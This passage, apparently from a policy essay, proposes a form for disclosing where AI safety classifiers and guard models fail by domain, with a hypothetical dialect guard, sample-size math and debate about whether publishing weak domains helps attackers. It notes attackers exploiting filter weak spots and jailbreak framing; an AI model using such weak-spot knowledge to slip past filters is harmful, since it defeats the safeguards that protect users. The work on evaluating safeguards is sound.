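The form below is this reference's own proposal. It borrows from the formats above and adds fields for a status, the traffic covered and an instruction for the deployer. A developer would fill in one form per domain. The entries here are for the imaginary guard from the first section, with further details invented as needed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Users' prompts in the dialect |
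| How it was chosen | Named before testing because many customers write in it; no other domains tested |
| Items | 250 harmful and 250 harmless, all written separately |
| Recall at the shipped threshold | 20% (95% interval: 15% to 25%) |
| False positive rate at the shipped threshold | 30% (24% to 36%) |
| Recall minus false positive rate | −10 points (−18 to −2) |
| AUROC | 0.45 (0.41 to 0.49), from yes-or-no verdicts only |
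| Status | Reversed |
| Traffic covered | All prompts in the web app, none sent through the API |
| What the deployer should do | Do not rely on the guard in this dialect. Use a detector that works in it, or human review. Do not flip the verdicts. |
| Version and date | Guard 1.2, threshold 0.5, tested 1 December 2026 |

The margin of error for a rate p measured on n items is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For recall, this is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 250), or about 5 points. For the false positive rate, it is about 6 points. The interval for the difference comes from the worked example in the first section.

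The AUROC of 0.45 comes from the two rates alone. A developer who has kept the underlying scores should calculate it from those instead, because they show whether a different threshold would help. Flipping the verdicts would not help much, because the guard would catch 80% of harmful prompts but also flag 70% of harmless ones.

The status follows from the interval for recall minus the false positive rate:

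| Status | Rule |
|---|---|
| Works | The whole interval is above a level that the developer set before testing |
| Weak | The whole interval is above zero, but not all of it is above that level |
| No better than chance | The interval includes zero, and the margin is 10 points or less |
| Reversed | The whole interval is below zero |
| Untested | There was no test, or the interval includes zero and the margin is more than 10 points |

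"Weak" is for cases like OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier. On the earlier estimate, its recall minus false positive rate is about 60 points for images of Black children and at least 84 points for the other groups. With a required level of 75 points and a large enough test, the result for Black children would be "weak" and the others would be "works". A developer could get "works" for every result by setting a low required level, so the level has to appear on the form.

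The status can't replace the two rates, because readers need both to see whom the detector's mistakes affect.

### How many items a domain needs

A developer planning a test doesn't yet know the classifier's recall or false positive rate, so the safe assumption is that both are 50%, where the uncertainty is largest. With n items per class, the margin of error on the difference between them is then 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n). For a margin of 0.1, n = 0.5 × (1.96 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 192.1, so the developer needs 193 harmful and 193 harmless items.

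| Margin | Items needed per class |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 49 |
| 10 points | 193 |
| 5 points | 769 |
| 2 points | 4,802 |

For 40 domains, a 10-point margin requires 15,440 items. If labelling takes a minute per item, that is about 257 hours, or six to seven weeks for one person. A large company can easily staff this, but it is a lot of work for two students writing a bachelor's thesis. Labelling costs more for rare languages and for material that needs experts.

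A test with 193 harmless items can show whether a detector is near chance, but it is too small to measure a low false positive rate. Even if none of the 193 sets off a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless items without a false alarm. Ordinary harmless text is usually easy to collect, so the harmless set can be larger than the harmful one.

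The items also have to be independent. Suppose the 250 prompts in each class of the dialect test were five versions each of 50 originals, and the guard always classified all five versions the same way. The test would effectively have only 50 items per class. The interval would run from −27 to +7 points, and the status would change from "reversed" to "untested".

### Testing many domains

The more domains a developer tests, the more will appear to fall short by chance. Suppose a detector exactly meets the required performance in each of 40 domains, and the developer tests each for a shortfall at the 5% significance level. About two domains (40 × 0.05) will still appear to fall short. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will is 87%.

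Luck can also hide failures. If the detector were at chance in all 40 domains, it would still look better than chance in about one and reversed in about one other. A developer who reported only the best result could present a useless detector as a working one, so the form should state how many domains the developer tested, and the developer should publish the results for all of them.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 40 domains, this raises the multiplier in the margin from 1.96 to about 3.23. If the dialect had been the worst of 40, its interval would run from about −22 to +2 points, so the developer could no longer be confident that the guard is reversed there. The guard would still clearly be nearly useless in the dialect.

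I don't want developers to use this correction to explain away bad results. It is better to use new items to retest the domains that look faulty, which takes much less work than enlarging all 40 tests. The deployer should assume the faults are real until the new results arrive.

### Would publication help attackers?

François and colleagues compare this objection to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. They point out that attackers find weaknesses on their own, and that security experts recommend several layers of defence so that no single weakness is fatal.

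This reply is convincing when attackers can try as often as they like, but less so when a failed attempt has consequences. Suppose a misuse filter misses 2% of attacks in 39 domains and 80% in one, and the company bans anyone the filter flags. An attacker who picks a domain at random gets through about 4% of the time, since (39 × 0.02 + 0.8) ÷ 40 ≈ 0.04. An attacker who has read a report naming the weak domain gets through 80% of the time. Without bans, the first attacker could keep trying and would succeed after about 25 tries on average, so keeping the weak domain secret would achieve little.

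A company has a good case for withholding some details about its filters against biological weapons, particularly if it closely monitors who triggers them. The case is weak for open guard models, which an attacker can download and test in private. It is also weak for the guard's failures on the dialect, because people who write in it need to know about them.

Developers can often publish the rates without the test items. Bugaud gives his rates for each domain but withholds the prompts, which he says would amount to a catalogue of tested jailbreaks. Attackers still learn something from his paper, including that requests phrased as engineering problems tend to get more help, but deployers need to know that too.

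### Lawsuits and the cost of being candid

Companies have reason to fear that what they publish will be used against them in lawsuits, since the Raines' lawyers are using OpenAI's own post and test scores this way. But Workado and Evolv got into trouble for advertising performance without providing the evidence or stating the limits. A company that has clearly published a weakness is harder to accuse of hiding it.

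A company is probably in the worst legal position if it publishes a weakness and then does nothing about it, because the document proves that the company knew. The form therefore pairs each failure with an instruction to the deployer, though the developer still has to work on a fix. Keeping the results internal offers limited protection, since a US court can order a company to hand them over. A developer can most reliably avoid damaging results by not testing, which is a strong argument against letting developers decide whether to test.

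Candid companies can also lose business, because publishing figures like OpenAI's for images of Black children or Facebook's for recall can make them look worse than competitors that disclose less.

Researchers disagree about whether buyers reward openness. François and colleagues say that buyers of general AI models did. But Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and how much safety and governance information a model card contained among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence against François and colleagues, because all 500 models were already popular and the study measured information by counting keywords, so a long card full of disclaimers would have scored well. Still, it gives developers little reason to expect that a frank card will attract customers.

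Shared tests would help, whether run on public data or, for illegal material, on closed servers. At present, a second organisation rarely checks the results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

If every supplier used the same form, buyers could also stop taking a lack of reported failures as a good sign, because a supplier that published no results would have "untested" in every row. A school comparing two products should normally prefer one marked "weak" to one marked "untested", because it can plan around a weakness it knows about.

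### Failures nobody knows about

A developer can't list failures it hasn't found. Anthropic's list of people exempt from its biological-weapons filters left out the contractors, apparently because Anthropic hadn't found that failure. A reporting form could make this problem worse if readers assumed it listed every failure.

The best protection is a rule that any domain not on the form counts as untested. Developers should also name the untested domains they can foresee, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended for model cards. A blanket statement that "other uses are untested" is true of every product, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The checklist by Chae and colleagues has tick-boxes for common untested domains, such as safety across languages.

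Users will find some of the remaining failures, so the form needs a contact address and a date for the next review. The procedure proposed by Dhar and colleagues would suit this well because it requires the developer to correct the card after confirming a reported flaw.

### Who should see what

Most of these objections concern particular details, so a developer can publish most of the form and restrict the rest. Three levels of access seem sufficient:

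| Reader | Ordinary domain, such as a dialect | Domain that an attacker could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The whole form | The status, the number of domains withheld and who has checked them |
| Deployers | The form, with detailed results | What to do, with as much detail as that requires |
| Evaluators and regulators | Everything, including test items | Everything, including test items |

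Not much in the middle level can stay secret. If a filter has hundreds of customers, an attacker can become one of them, so a developer should assume that anything it sends to all deployers will leak.

Anthropic already has an arrangement of this kind with METR, although it covers the company's risks in general, not just its detectors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

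The first results under closer access were mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

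Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to redact anything in it, but it redacted nothing. This is probably because those reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, while the later team saw far more sensitive material. Giving evaluators better access doesn't necessarily let the public see more evidence.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Detector reports should include the same disclosures. A reader who knows that two domains are missing from a report, and that an outside evaluator rates the detector "no better than chance" in one of them, can at least ask for a second safeguard.

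However, the permitted reasons for redaction should be narrower for detectors. A competitor would learn very little about how to build a better guard from an existing guard's error rate in a dialect. Developers should be allowed to withhold some results to protect against attackers, but not to avoid commercial embarrassment.

### A duty to test and to switch off

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in 2011 that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues cite this argument and reply that the readers of model cards are technically capable. This is true of many engineers, but a school district buying a weapons scanner may have nobody who can interpret an AUROC.

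Technical readers can ignore a card too. The Norwegian students' card labeled their result "in-domain", but Workado still advertised it as applying to every kind of text, and more detail on the card would probably not have prevented that.

A company could also engage in "safetywashing", publishing metrics that make it look safe without improving safety. Vladimirova and colleagues admit that developers could game their cards by choosing favourable prompts, and that the cards' value depends on other incentives and independent scrutiny. I think the critics are right that a form alone is too weak for the most dangerous uses.

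If developers had a duty to test, they would no longer benefit from not knowing where their systems fail. Someone other than the developer should choose at least some of the test domains, because developers will tend to pick those where they expect to do well. The duty should also be greater when the stakes are higher, since requiring 15,440 labelled items from every student who releases a classifier would mostly reduce the number of free classifiers.

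A duty to switch off a detector where it fails makes sense for the dialect. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts in that dialect are harmful. The guard blocks 2 of those 10 and 297 of the 990 harmless ones, so switching it off lets 2 more harmful prompts through but avoids blocking 297 harmless ones. Blocking 20% of prompts at random would also stop about 2 harmful ones, but would block only 198 harmless ones.

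The same rule would be a mistake for OpenAI's image classifier, because switching it off for images of Black children would raise the number of missed abusive images from 387 per 1,000 to all 1,000. Deployers should therefore have to switch off a detector only where it performs at chance or worse. Where it is weak but better than chance, they should have to keep it running and add another safeguard.

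Switching off the guard only for the dialect is difficult because the deployer needs a way to recognise the dialect, and software that does this will make its own mistakes. Without a replacement for the guard, the AI system's own training may be the only protection left, and the deployer may have to restrict what the chatbot does for everyone or delay the launch. A regulator could require any of these measures only if somebody had first measured how often the guard is wrong in the dialect.
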